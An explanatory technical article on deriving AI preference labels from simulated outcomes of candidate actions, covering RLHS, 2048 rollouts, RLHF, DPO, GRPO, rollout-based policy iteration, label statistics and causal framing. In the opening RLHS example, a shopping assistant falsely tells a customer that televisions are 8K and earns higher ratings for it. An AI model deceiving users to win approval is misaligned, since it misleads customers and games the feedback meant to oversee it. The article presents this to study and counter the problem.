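# Learning preference labels from simulated consequences of candidate actions

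## What a label from simulated consequences is

Developers often train AI models on preference labels, which mark one option as better than another in a given situation. Usually a person or a second model reads the options and supplies the label. For a consequence-based label, a simulator runs each option forward to an outcome, and the option with the better outcome gets the preference. The simulator may be exact program code, such as a game; a world model, which is trained to predict what follows an action; or a language model playing a human user.

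*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer insists on an 8K television, but none of the shop's three sets is 8K. One shopping assistant says that two of them are, while another, trained differently, admits that none is. Before the consequences are known, the false answer is more welcome. If a simulator plays out both answers, the first customer buys a set and discovers that it isn't 8K, and the second leaves with nothing. *RLHS* scores a purchase that fails the requirement at −1 and no purchase at 0, so the label marks the honest answer as better. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K set when another costs $1,438 gets 0.77. In the training data, a language model in the customer's role compares the answers after seeing the simulated result, and the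 numerical score is used to check the assistant afterwards.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Pick a decision point, a situation from which at least two actions are open, and save it so that every action starts from the same place.
2. Propose candidate actions. These can be moves, reasoning steps, replies or tool calls.
3. Simulate. Take each candidate in the simulator and let a continuation policy choose everything after it. One sampled course of events is a simulated run; the literature calls it a rollout.
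4. Judge the outcomes. The evaluator can be a person, a model or a fixed rule.
5. Train the model on the comparison.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, go through all five with 2048, a puzzle in which the player pushes every tile in one direction and equal tiles merge. A vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) plays the game while the program saves 1,024 distinct positions. The program then restores each position and tries all four moves. After each move, a frozen copy of the same model plays on, up to ten decisions in total, and the program repeats this four times per move. It judges the results by the game's own score.

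In one of these positions, pushing left and pushing right both earn 24 points immediately, but over the simulated runs right gains 144 points on average and left gains 67. Training then makes the model more likely to choose right. After training on labels from the game 2048 alone, models of three sizes improved their average progress across 34 games by 13 to 29 percentage points. The ablations vary the source game, the training algorithm and the way of collecting positions, so they don't show how much of this gain comes from looking ten decisions ahead rather than one.

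### Three other places a label can come from

The most familiar source of preference labels is a person who reads two replies and picks one. These labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) summarizes the method in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model. The person contributes things that are hard to simulate, such as taste or knowing whether an explanation made sense to them. But unless a reply's value lies in the text itself, the person has to guess what the reply will lead to, which makes the judgement foresight feedback. In the television case, the guess is unreliable because the customer cannot see the specifications and has to rely on what the assistant says about them.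 A confident false claim makes the customer expect a better outcome and therefore raises the rating.

A model can read the conversations instead of a person to save money. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that extra candidate answers are relatively cheap to generate while human labels are expensive. The model may also know more facts than a shopper, but it still works only from the text and whatever its prompt adds. The basic feedback prompt in Liang and colleagues' work contains the customer's requirement, the prices and the two conversations, but no specification sheet, so the same invented feature can mislead the model. Adding the sheet would let the model detect this particular lie, but it would still have to guess what the customer does next.

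A label can also come from the real outcome of the action taken, which requires no prediction and so avoids simulator error. However, Yang and colleagues point out that a recorded course of play leaves the alternatives at each decision point unobserved, and that its final result mixes many choices together, so the result can be bad after a good move or good after a poor one. One partial remedy is to pool many records and look for near-identical situations in which different runs took different actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) does this for language-model agents, comparing the average final success of runs that took one action with that of runs that took another. It accurately describes the resulting labels as observational contrasts, since two situations can match on everything in the record and still differ in something that affected both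 the choice and the result.

Simulation gives an outcome for every candidate action, from the same starting point, as many times as the budget allows. It can include actions that no one should try on a real customer. The evaluator then gives hindsight feedback, a judgement made after seeing an outcome. But the label can reflect only what the simulator contains. If simulated customers never return a television, the nuisance of returning one doesn't affect the label, however much it matters to real customers.

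### Action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on numerical feedback about its actions, has precise terms for what the simulated runs estimate. A state $s$ is the situation at a decision point. A reward is a number for how well a step went, such as points gained. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$ in each state. A language model is a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is what the model writes next.

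The action value is the total reward to expect from taking an action and then following the policy for a fixed number of steps $H$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

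In the 2048 position, 144 and 67 points are estimates of the action values of pushing right and pushing left, each from four runs. Suppose for simplicity that the policy pushes left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. Then the state value is 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 144 = 74.7, so pushing right has an advantage of 69.3 and pushing left has an advantage of −7.7. If the policy instead chose each move half the time, the state value would be 105.5 and the advantages would be 38.5 and −38.5. The difference between the two advantages, called the margin, is 77 points in both cases because the state value cancels out. A procedure that compares actions at a single decision point therefore doesn't need to estimate $V$.

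The superscript on $Q$ identifies the policy that chooses the actions after the candidate action. Pushing right is worth 144 points to a player who then continues like the frozen model, but a stronger player might do better after pushing left. Some work avoids this issue by assuming perfect play afterwards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, draws artificial preference labels from advantages under the optimal policy, which suits controlled experiments where the experimenters specify the reward. Outside such settings, the optimal policy isn't available, so the label depends on how the policy that finished the runs acts.

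### From comparisons to a trained model

Evaluators are inconsistent and four runs are few, so some labels will point the wrong way. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each option a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

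In the television example, the honest answer scores 0 and the false one scores −1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so an evaluator who behaves as the model assumes would pick the honest answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 5 and 4 would give the same result, since only the difference counts, and a difference of 3 would give 95. Because the probability depends on the scale of the scores, anyone who uses simulated scores this way has to choose a scale first. With the raw 77-point margin from the 2048 example, the probability would be almost exactly 1, even though the margin rests on four runs a side.

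Three methods of training on such comparisons are common. *WildTrace* (2026) lists direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning among the usual stages of a language model's training after pre-training, with group-relative training as a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

**Reward model with PPO.** The older method first trains a reward model, a network that takes a situation and a reply and returns a score, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the labels in the data. The policy then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how much any single update can gain from changing a reply's probability. A separate penalty discourages drift from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text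 similar to its training data. To compute advantages, PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the state value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed. When the labels come from simulation, the simulated runs end once the reward model has its data, and the reward model then has to predict from the situation and reply alone which replies would have turned out well.

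**DPO.** Direct preference optimization does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against drift is the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled, where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Solve that for the reward and it becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $h(y)$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of a reply $y$ to prompt $x$ above its starting level. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is then:

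$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO trains on a stored file of pairs, which suits labels from simulations that have already been run. But the standard loss uses only which reply won, so it treats a pair that differed by 77 points in simulation the same as a pair that differed by one point.

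**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the numbers and drops the critic. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), each answer gets a reward, and the group's own average stands in for the state value:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Yang and colleagues use simulated consequences as the rewards in this calculation. They rescale the average gains at each position so that the best move gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, which puts pushing left at 0.33 in the example above. During training the model names a move and receives that move's stored reward, with no new simulation runs. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, a near-tie between moves can change the policy as much as a clear win. If two answers in a group of four name one move and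 two name another, they get the same advantages whether the rewards are 1 and 0.33 or 1 and 0.99.

The choice of algorithm is largely independent of the label source. Liang and colleagues train on hindsight labels with both PPO and DPO, and Yang and colleagues use the same table of rewards with GRPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms and get gains from all three.

### Training time and run time

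A system can also simulate its options when it acts and take the one with the best outcome. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both uses for agents that work through text. One of its run-time examples is WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that prompts a language model to describe the page each candidate action would lead to, then picks an action based on those descriptions. A comparison produces a consequence-based label only if it is used in training. WebDreamer's first four steps are the same as in labelling, but in the fifth the agent executes the chosen action, and the model isn't trained on the comparison.

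Simulated runs can be used to label training data or to search for a move at run time, and the two uses require computation at different stages. Yang and colleagues use 1,024 positions, with four moves per position and four runs per move. This comes to 16,384 simulated runs, or at most about 147,000 model decisions after the opening moves, and they do it once for each model they train. The trained model chooses a move from the screen without any runs, so it can also play games for which no one has built a way to save and restore positions. A run-time search of the same depth would need the simulator and up to 144 extra model decisions before every move. The label generator in *CrowdDirector* (2026), a system that steers simulated crowds by written instructions, also works offline. It clones the simulation for every candidate action and makes eight slightly varied runs of five steps each.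 The policy that later directs the crowd needs neither the clones nor the extra runs.

Some systems both plan and learn from preference labels. Li and colleagues cite Agent Q, which searches a tree of possible actions before it acts and also trains with DPO on its successful and failed attempts. The pairs used for DPO are preference labels. The search that selects Agent Q's next action is planning, and it would work the same way if no training followed.

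## Turning simulated runs into a comparison between actions

Most simulated runs involve chance, so the action that does better in one run may be worse on average. A labelling procedure therefore has to repeat the runs and decide whether the difference is large enough to record a preference. Researchers worked out how to do this in the 2000s on small control problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a cart, where simulation takes little computation and they could easily see whether the trained policy worked.

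### The basic algorithm

At one decision point $s$:

1. Run each candidate action $a$ forward $K$ times under the continuation policy, and add up the rewards in each run. Call the total for run $i$ $R_i(s,a)$.
2. Average the totals for each action:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i(s,a)$$

3. For each pair of candidates, test whether the gap between the two averages is larger than chance would plausibly produce.
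4. If it is, store a label: in $s$, this action is better than that one. If it isn't, store nothing.

More runs bring the average closer to the action value in the simulator, which is the wrong number if the simulator is wrong.

Developers do this at many decision points and train a policy on the labels. The new policy then becomes the continuation policy. This changes the action values, so the old labels are out of date and developers repeat the process. This loop is called rollout-based policy iteration. If every action value were exact and the policy could represent the best action everywhere, each round would improve the policy until it was optimal. Sampled runs and imperfect learners remove that guarantee, so developers commonly stop when the new policy does no better in simulation than the old one.

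### From a clear winner to every clear pair

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, treated the problem as classification, with the situation as the input and the best action as the category. At each sampled state they ran every action and applied a two-sample t-test, which compares the difference between two actions' average results with the variation among their runs. If one action clearly beat all the others, they stored it as a positive example and the rest as negative examples. If no action clearly won, they stored just the clearly bad actions as negative examples. If all the actions looked equally good, they stored nothing.

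With about 200 decision points, this method learned to balance the pole in one or two rounds, starting from random behavior. Learning the harder task of balancing a simulated bicycle and riding it to a target a kilometer away took about 5,000 decision points when Lagoudakis and Parr spread them evenly over the possible states, but as few as 1,000 when they drew them from the states the improved policy would visit. One can find those states before the improved policy exists by simulating a ride and, in every state along the way, using runs to find the action that policy would take. *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, from the same year, reported results on both tasks with neural networks as well as the support vector machines used in the shorter paper.

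Storing a label only when one action clearly beats all the others wastes simulation. Suppose four actions lead to success 80%, 79%, 40% and 38% of the time. No practical number of runs will separate the top two, so this procedure finds no winner and discards every run at that state. But the runs are enough to show that each of the top two actions beats each of the bottom two, which gives four usable labels.

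*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) proposed keeping all such pairs, including those in which neither action is the best. Cheng and colleagues trained a label ranker, a model that ranks the available actions for each situation. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller account, with two case studies.

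The first study uses the pole and a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Both tasks normally have three actions (push left, push right, do nothing). Fürnkranz and colleagues also divided the same range of force into 5, 9 and 17 levels, which makes a unique best action less likely. They varied the number of decision points from 10 to 200, the maximum number of runs from 10 to 200, and the significance level of the t-test from 0.025 to 0.1. They tried each of the 75 resulting settings ten times. A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps or got the car out in fewer than 75 steps.

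The table shows how much of the simulation each rule turned into training data, averaged over these experiments.

| Task | Actions | States used: winner only | States used: every clear pair | Possible pairs kept: winner only | Possible pairs kept: every clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
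| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

Nine actions make 36 possible pairs. On the pole task, the winner-only rule produced an average of about two labels per state, while the pairwise rule produced nearly twenty.

The extra labels improved the policies too. As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate fell under the winner-only rule and stayed about the same under the pairwise rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues also trained the label ranker only on pairs that included a clear winner, and its success rate fell as well. So the gain came from the additional pairs, not the change of learner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2003 method, though, because the winner-only baseline left out the negative examples that Lagoudakis and Parr took from states without a winner.

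### Outcomes that don't fit on one scale

A t-test requires numerical outcomes, but some outcomes have no natural numerical value. In the second case study, on chemotherapy, the outcomes that matter are survival, tumor size and the drug's toxicity. In 2009, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on the same simulated patients by combining these outcomes into one reward. This required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a death, and they noted that these quantities strongly influenced the results.

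The simulator tracks tumor size and toxicity for six months, and each month the policy picks one of four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 of the maximum. For a patient with a tumor size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, the model's equations give a tumor size of 0.98 and a toxicity of 1.25 after a month at the full dose. After a month at the lowest dose, the tumor grows to 2.06 and toxicity falls to 0.17. The risk of death depends on the sum of tumor size and toxicity, which is about 2.2 in both cases. Ranking these results therefore requires deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumor is worth.

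Fürnkranz and colleagues left that undecided. Their rule for comparing two simulated treatments was:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, survival wins.
- If the patient dies under both, there is no comparison.
- If the patient survives both, a treatment wins only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumor size, and better on one of them. This is Pareto dominance.

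The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. For each pair of doses in a given state, the researchers simulated ten pairs of treatments, counted the wins on each side, and applied a sign test at the 0.1 level. A sign test calculates how likely a count at least this lopsided would be if each side were equally likely to win. An 8–2 result passes a one-sided test, but if only three of the ten pairs have a winner, even 3–0 fails, because it would happen by luck one time in eight. Partial orders therefore produce fewer labels from the same number of runs.

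Fürnkranz and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones, comparing the learned policy with the four constant doses and with a random dose each month. The learned policy reached a combination of tumor size and toxicity that no random mixture of the constant-dose policies could match. It also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin. This is decent evidence that labels can come from outcomes that have no common scale. It isn't evidence about treating real patients, because the test patients were simulated with the same equations as the training patients, and those equations describe chemotherapy in general rather than any particular cancer.

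### How many runs a label needs

Suppose each run ends in success or failure, and the true success rates are 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B. How often will the label correctly favor A?

A single run of A has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a single run of B has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If all runs are independent, the gap between the two averages has a mean of 0.1 and this standard deviation:

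$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 + 0.25}{K}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Now treat the gap as normally distributed. With $\Phi(z)$ as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, A comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{0.7/\sqrt{K}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{7}\right)$$

With 8 runs per action this is $\Phi(0.404)$, or 66%. With 64 runs it is $\Phi(1.143)$, or 87%. For the comparison to be right 95% of the time, $\sqrt{K}/7$ has to reach 1.645, so $K$ has to be about 133 runs per action.

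The approximation is good even at 8 runs if a coin toss breaks ties. In an exact count, A is ahead 56% of the time, B is ahead 25%, and they tie about 18%.

For other success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of runs needed for 95% accuracy is

$$K \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The number of runs needed rises with the inverse square of the margin between the two rates. Distinguishing rates of 0.8 and 0.5 takes about 13 runs per action, while distinguishing 0.55 and 0.5 takes about 540.

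These figures are for a procedure that stores a label every time. A significance test changes them because it discards the unclear cases. The next table uses the same two actions but keeps a label only when the gap is more than 1.645 standard deviations from zero in either direction.

| Runs per action | Correct labels, no test | Pairs that pass the test | Correct labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
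| 8 | 66% | 13% | 84% |
| 64 | 87% | 31% | 99% |
| 133 | 95% | 50% | 99.9% |

A pair of actions can fail the test even when one is better than the other. With 8 runs, the test discards 87% of pairs whose true success rates differ by ten percentage points. When these pairs do pass, their stored margins are too large, because the measured gap must exceed 0.41, at least four times the true gap.

If the simulator lets the developer fix its random numbers, the developer can reduce the noise with little extra computation by giving each run of A the same random events as the matching run of B. Some of the luck then cancels out. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the gap and so halves the number of runs needed.

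### Spending a limited number of runs

Using a fixed $K$ at every decision point wastes runs. For example, suppose there are 100 decision points with two actions each, where the success rates are 0.8 and 0.5 at 80 of them and 0.6 and 0.5 at the other 20. The 20 closer comparisons need 133 runs per action, and using that number everywhere takes 26,600 runs. If the margins were known in advance, 7,400 runs would be enough, including 5,320 for the 20 closer comparisons.

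The margins aren't known in advance, but a procedure can estimate them as it goes. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008) noticed that most of the 2003 method's effort went to states where the actions were equal or nearly so, and much of the rest to states where the answer was already clear. In *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, they borrowed a method from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each state is treated as a machine, and one play is one simulated run of every action in that state. When a state has a clear best action, the procedure stores the example and replaces the state with a new one.

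Their simplest rule, called Count, always picks the decision point with the fewest plays so far. A rule called SUCB1 picks the point with the highest value of

$$\hat{\Delta}(s) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + c(s)}}$$

where $\hat{\Delta}(s)$ is the estimated margin between the best two actions and $c(s)$ is the number of plays. A point with a margin of 0.30 after 24 plays scores 0.50. A point with a margin of 0.05 after 3 plays scores 0.55 and goes first, because so little is known about it. If its margin stays small, its score soon drops and the runs go elsewhere.

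To decide when an answer is clear, Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis replaced the t-test, which assumes normally distributed errors, with a condition based on Hoeffding's inequality, which only assumes that the outcomes are bounded:

$$\hat{\Delta}(s) \ge \sqrt{\frac{(b_2-b_1)^2}{2\,c(s)} \ln\frac{|A|-1}{\delta}}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $b_2-b_1$ is the range within which the difference between two runs can fall, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of picking the wrong action. The condition is cautious. With two actions, success-or-failure outcomes (a range of 2) and $\delta = 0.05$, an estimated margin of 0.1 needs about 600 runs per action to meet it. The guarantee applies to a single check after a fixed number of runs. A procedure that checks after every run has many more chances to stop while a worse action is ahead by chance, so its error rate can be higher than $\delta$.

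The experiments used the pole and the car again, with 375 training runs per method. On the pole task, SUCB1 had found 180 successful policies after 4,000 samples per run, which made it six times as likely to succeed as the fixed allocation. The fixed allocation found none with fewer than 2,000 samples. Across the two tasks, the savings reached a factor of ten. The car task produced good policies even with $\delta$ set to 0.5, so the accuracy of individual labels mattered less than one might expect. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis suggest that this was because the tasks had little randomness and the classifier smoothed over wrong labels. Both explanations would need to be rechecked for a noisier task or a learner that memorizes its data.

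Most of this saving doesn't require a clever selection rule. A companion paper, *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008), compares Count with the fixed allocation mathematically, assuming that action values change smoothly between states and that near-ties are rare. Count needs fewer runs by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss in value, because it stops running simulations from easy states.

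Runs can also be divided unevenly among the actions at one decision point. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis found in preliminary tests that this alone saved little, but their tasks had only three actions. Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh (2010), in *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, tested up to 100 actions by adding copies of inferior ones. They split the budget of runs at each state into phases and dropped the action with the lowest average after each phase. The advantage over equal allocation grew with the number of actions, and a simulated car reached its goal up to 70 steps sooner. Dropping actions early suits a search for the best action but is less suitable for pairwise labels, because the weaker actions get too few runs to be compared reliably with each other.

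A more extreme way to use the budget is to run each action only once per decision point and use as many decision points as possible. *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2016) proposes this and derives an upper limit on the error of each training round. With $N$ decision points and $K$ runs per action at each point, one part of the limit shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and another as $1/\sqrt{KN}$. If 12,800 runs are available for each action, spreading them over 12,800 points instead of 100 leaves the $1/\sqrt{KN}$ part about the same and makes the $1/\sqrt{N}$ part about 11 times smaller. Individual labels are then very noisy, but the noise averages out over similar situations.

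This result is compatible with the figure of 133 runs, which is the number needed to trust one particular label. But it depends on conditions that may not hold. The learner must use the estimated values from every state, without testing them or discarding any, and the number of decision points must be large compared with the learner's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The result also counts only simulated runs, so it ignores any other work needed to add a decision point. Repeated runs are more useful where saving a state or writing good candidates takes a lot of work, or where a small set of labels has to serve as a reference for checking others. Yang and colleagues' procedure for 2048, which uses few runs per move and many positions, is fairly close to what Lazaric and colleagues recommend.

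Longer runs also use up more of the budget. Lazaric and colleagues discount rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, and find that fairly short runs from many states are usually the better use of a simulator. The right length depends on $\gamma$. Rewards more than 90 steps away carry less than 1% of the total weight when $\gamma$ is 0.95, but when $\gamma$ is 0.99 that threshold is about 460 steps.

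### Choosing candidates and a test

Comparing more candidates at each decision point gives more labels per run, because each run counts in several comparisons. Five actions with $K$ runs each take $5K$ runs and allow ten comparisons, while ten comparisons at ten different points would take $20K$ runs. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried comparing only two random actions per state on the pole task, which has five actions. For the same number of labels, the policies were about as good as when all five were compared, but the labels took more simulation. Comparing two at a time makes sense when proposing a candidate takes more work than simulating it, or when covering many situations matters more than the number of runs.

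The candidates also need to be different enough to have different consequences. When the number of force levels rose from three to nine, the share of pairs with a clear difference fell from 63% to 54% for the pole and from 35% to 28% for the car, since neighboring levels do nearly the same thing. The same problem can occur when a language model samples several replies to one prompt, if the replies are paraphrases of each other. But a candidate that the policy would never choose gives an easy label with little to learn from it.

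The t-test takes the size of the differences into account, while the sign test only counts wins, so the two can disagree. If action A gains 10 points in nine runs out of ten and loses 200 in the tenth, while action B always scores 0, A wins 90% of the pairs but averages −11. When rare disasters matter, it is right to compare averages, using enough runs to see a disaster. The sign test is the natural choice when outcomes can only be ranked, or when the numbers are so arbitrary that their averages mean little. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the sign test as more conservative than the t-test, but report that both gave essentially the same qualitative results in their preliminary experiments.

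Comparing more pairs of actions produces more false preference labels with any test. Five actions make ten pairs, so testing each pair at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about 500 false labels per thousand states in which all five actions are equally good.

### What to store

The simplest option is a binary label that records only that A is better than B. It fits the Bradley–Terry model and standard DPO, it works for outcomes that have no numerical scale, and one extreme run can't distort it. But it treats trivial and serious differences alike. If one policy makes ten mistakes that lose a point each, and another makes a single mistake that loses 77 points, a learner that counts mistakes will prefer the second policy.

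This is the case for storing the margin. Lazaric and colleagues weight each mistake by its regret, the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one:

$$\max_{a} \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,\pi(s))$$

An earlier analysis by Fern and colleagues gave a guarantee that weakened as the smallest margin in the problem shrank, so a single near-tie could make it useless. Weighting by regret removes that dependence, because confusing two nearly equal actions causes almost no regret. The drawback is that margins depend on the scale of the reward, and their estimates are too large on average if the file contains only pairs that passed a test on few runs.

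Weighting also reduces the need to discard near-ties. Discarding them makes sense with binary labels, which would otherwise give them full weight, but it leaves less data for states where the actions are hard to tell apart. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis warn that repeatedly replacing such states can narrow the range of states in the training set. When they tried replacing unpromising states early, they got no further improvement.

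A full ranking gives the most information about the order of the actions, including which one to try if the best isn't available. Fürnkranz and colleagues' ranker trains a separate model for each pair of actions and combines their votes, so 17 actions require 136 models. That is feasible for a fixed list of actions, but free-form replies have no such list, so the pairs have to be used to train a single model that takes the replies' text as input.

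Rankings built from win rates can also be inconsistent. Suppose action A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine, although all three average 5. More runs won't remove this cycle, because it comes from the distributions of outcomes rather than from sampling error. Saving the result of every run makes it possible to detect such cycles, and to switch between binary labels, margins and rankings later without repeating the simulations.

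## Whether the labels are counterfactual

People often call consequence-based labels counterfactual because they depend on what follows actions that the system may never take. In causal inference, a counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case that has already turned out some other way. Most consequence-based labels describe what tends to happen after an action, so they aren't counterfactual in this narrower sense. The difference affects which labels are safe to train on.

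### Three levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, each requiring information that the level below can't supply.

- **Association**, written $P(y \mid x)$, is about what one observation tells you about another. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to find that out.
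- **Intervention**, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, is about what happens if someone sets $x$ from outside. What happens to sales if a shop doubles its price? Old records can't settle this on their own, because earlier price rises happened under particular market conditions. An experiment can.
- **Counterfactual**, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, is about what $y$ would have been under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. What would Joe earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and his two years of college? Experiments alone can't answer this, because no one can treat a patient and then go back and withhold the treatment.

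Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the hidden conditions from what happened, change the action, and predict the outcome under the same hidden conditions. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that if there are no observations to infer from, the same procedure gives the answer to an interventional question.

That is the situation of a fresh simulated run. The program starts from the decision point, sets the action, and draws every chance event anew. The average over many runs estimates

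$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{outcome} \mid s,\ do(a),\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

which is the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ under one continuation policy, with the intervention written out. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, classify action values the same way: they answer "what would happen if", not "what would have happened if".

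Papers use "counterfactual" loosely, though. *Do-JEPA* (2026) applies it to a question about an action that a planner hasn't taken yet. *CollabLLM*, which trains assistants with simulated users, calls its reward a causal effect, which is the more accurate term.

### Two types of user

Suppose half of an assistant's users succeed only with reply A and the other half only with reply B, and the conversation so far doesn't reveal which half a user belongs to. Each run draws a new user, so each reply succeeds half the time and there is no preference to record.

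A real user who received A and failed must need B, because A fails only for users who need B. If that same user had received B instead, the predicted outcome would be success.

| | Fresh runs | Same user, after A failed | Same user, after A succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Success with B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The certainty in the last two columns comes from the assumption about types, not from the success rates. Both rates would also be 0.5 if every attempt were a coin toss, but then B would have worked in half the cases where A failed. They would also be 0.5 if half of the users succeeded with either reply and half with neither, but then B would have failed in every case where A failed. An experiment that tries one reply on each user can't distinguish these three cases.

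### Which answer to train on

A policy that can't see the user's type should learn from the fresh-run values, because it has to choose an action before the type is revealed. Counterfactual labels can mislead it even when they are all correct.

Suppose 60% of users need A, 40% need B, and the current policy always picks A. A developer collects the failed conversations and works out what would have helped in each. Every label favors B, since A fails only for users who need B. Training on those labels moves the policy from A to B and lowers its success rate from 60% to 40%.

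Including the successes too fixes this, giving 60 labels for A and 40 for B in every hundred conversations. More generally, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that if the causal model is right, counterfactual outcomes averaged over cases as they naturally occur equal the interventional outcome.

The outcomes themselves have to be averaged before replies are compared, however. Suppose the even-split example had a third reply, which asks what the user needs and then gives the right help. It always succeeds, but the extra turn lowers its score by 0.1. Averaged over fresh runs, it scores 0.9 and the other two replies score 0.5 each. Yet for any particular user, the matching reply scores 1, so asking never ranks first. A dataset that stored only the best reply for each user in hindsight would therefore never contain the question, even though asking is this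 policy's best option.

If the policy can see the type, the type belongs in the state $s$, and fresh runs from that state already give the right answer. Likewise, if A fails and the user stays, the failure becomes part of the conversation, and fresh runs from the next decision point should favor B. This requires simulated users to stay consistent with their own history.

### What hindsight is good for

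Counterfactual reasoning helps separate an action's effect from luck. Mesnard and colleagues use the example of Alice, who plays badly in a soccer game that her team wins because her partner Megan is excellent. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes all of Alice's actions more likely. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and Alice expected an even game, her actions get an advantage of 1. If teams with a player like Megan win 95% of the time, the expected score given Megan's skill is 0.9, and the advantage drops to 0.1.

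Mesnard and colleagues prove that this kind of correction introduces no bias and never increases the variance of the advantage estimate, as long as the hindsight information is independent of the action given the state. Megan's skill meets this condition, but a customer's decision whether to buy a television doesn't if the assistant's reply influenced it. Subtracting the expected result given that decision would then remove part of the reply's effect from the estimate.

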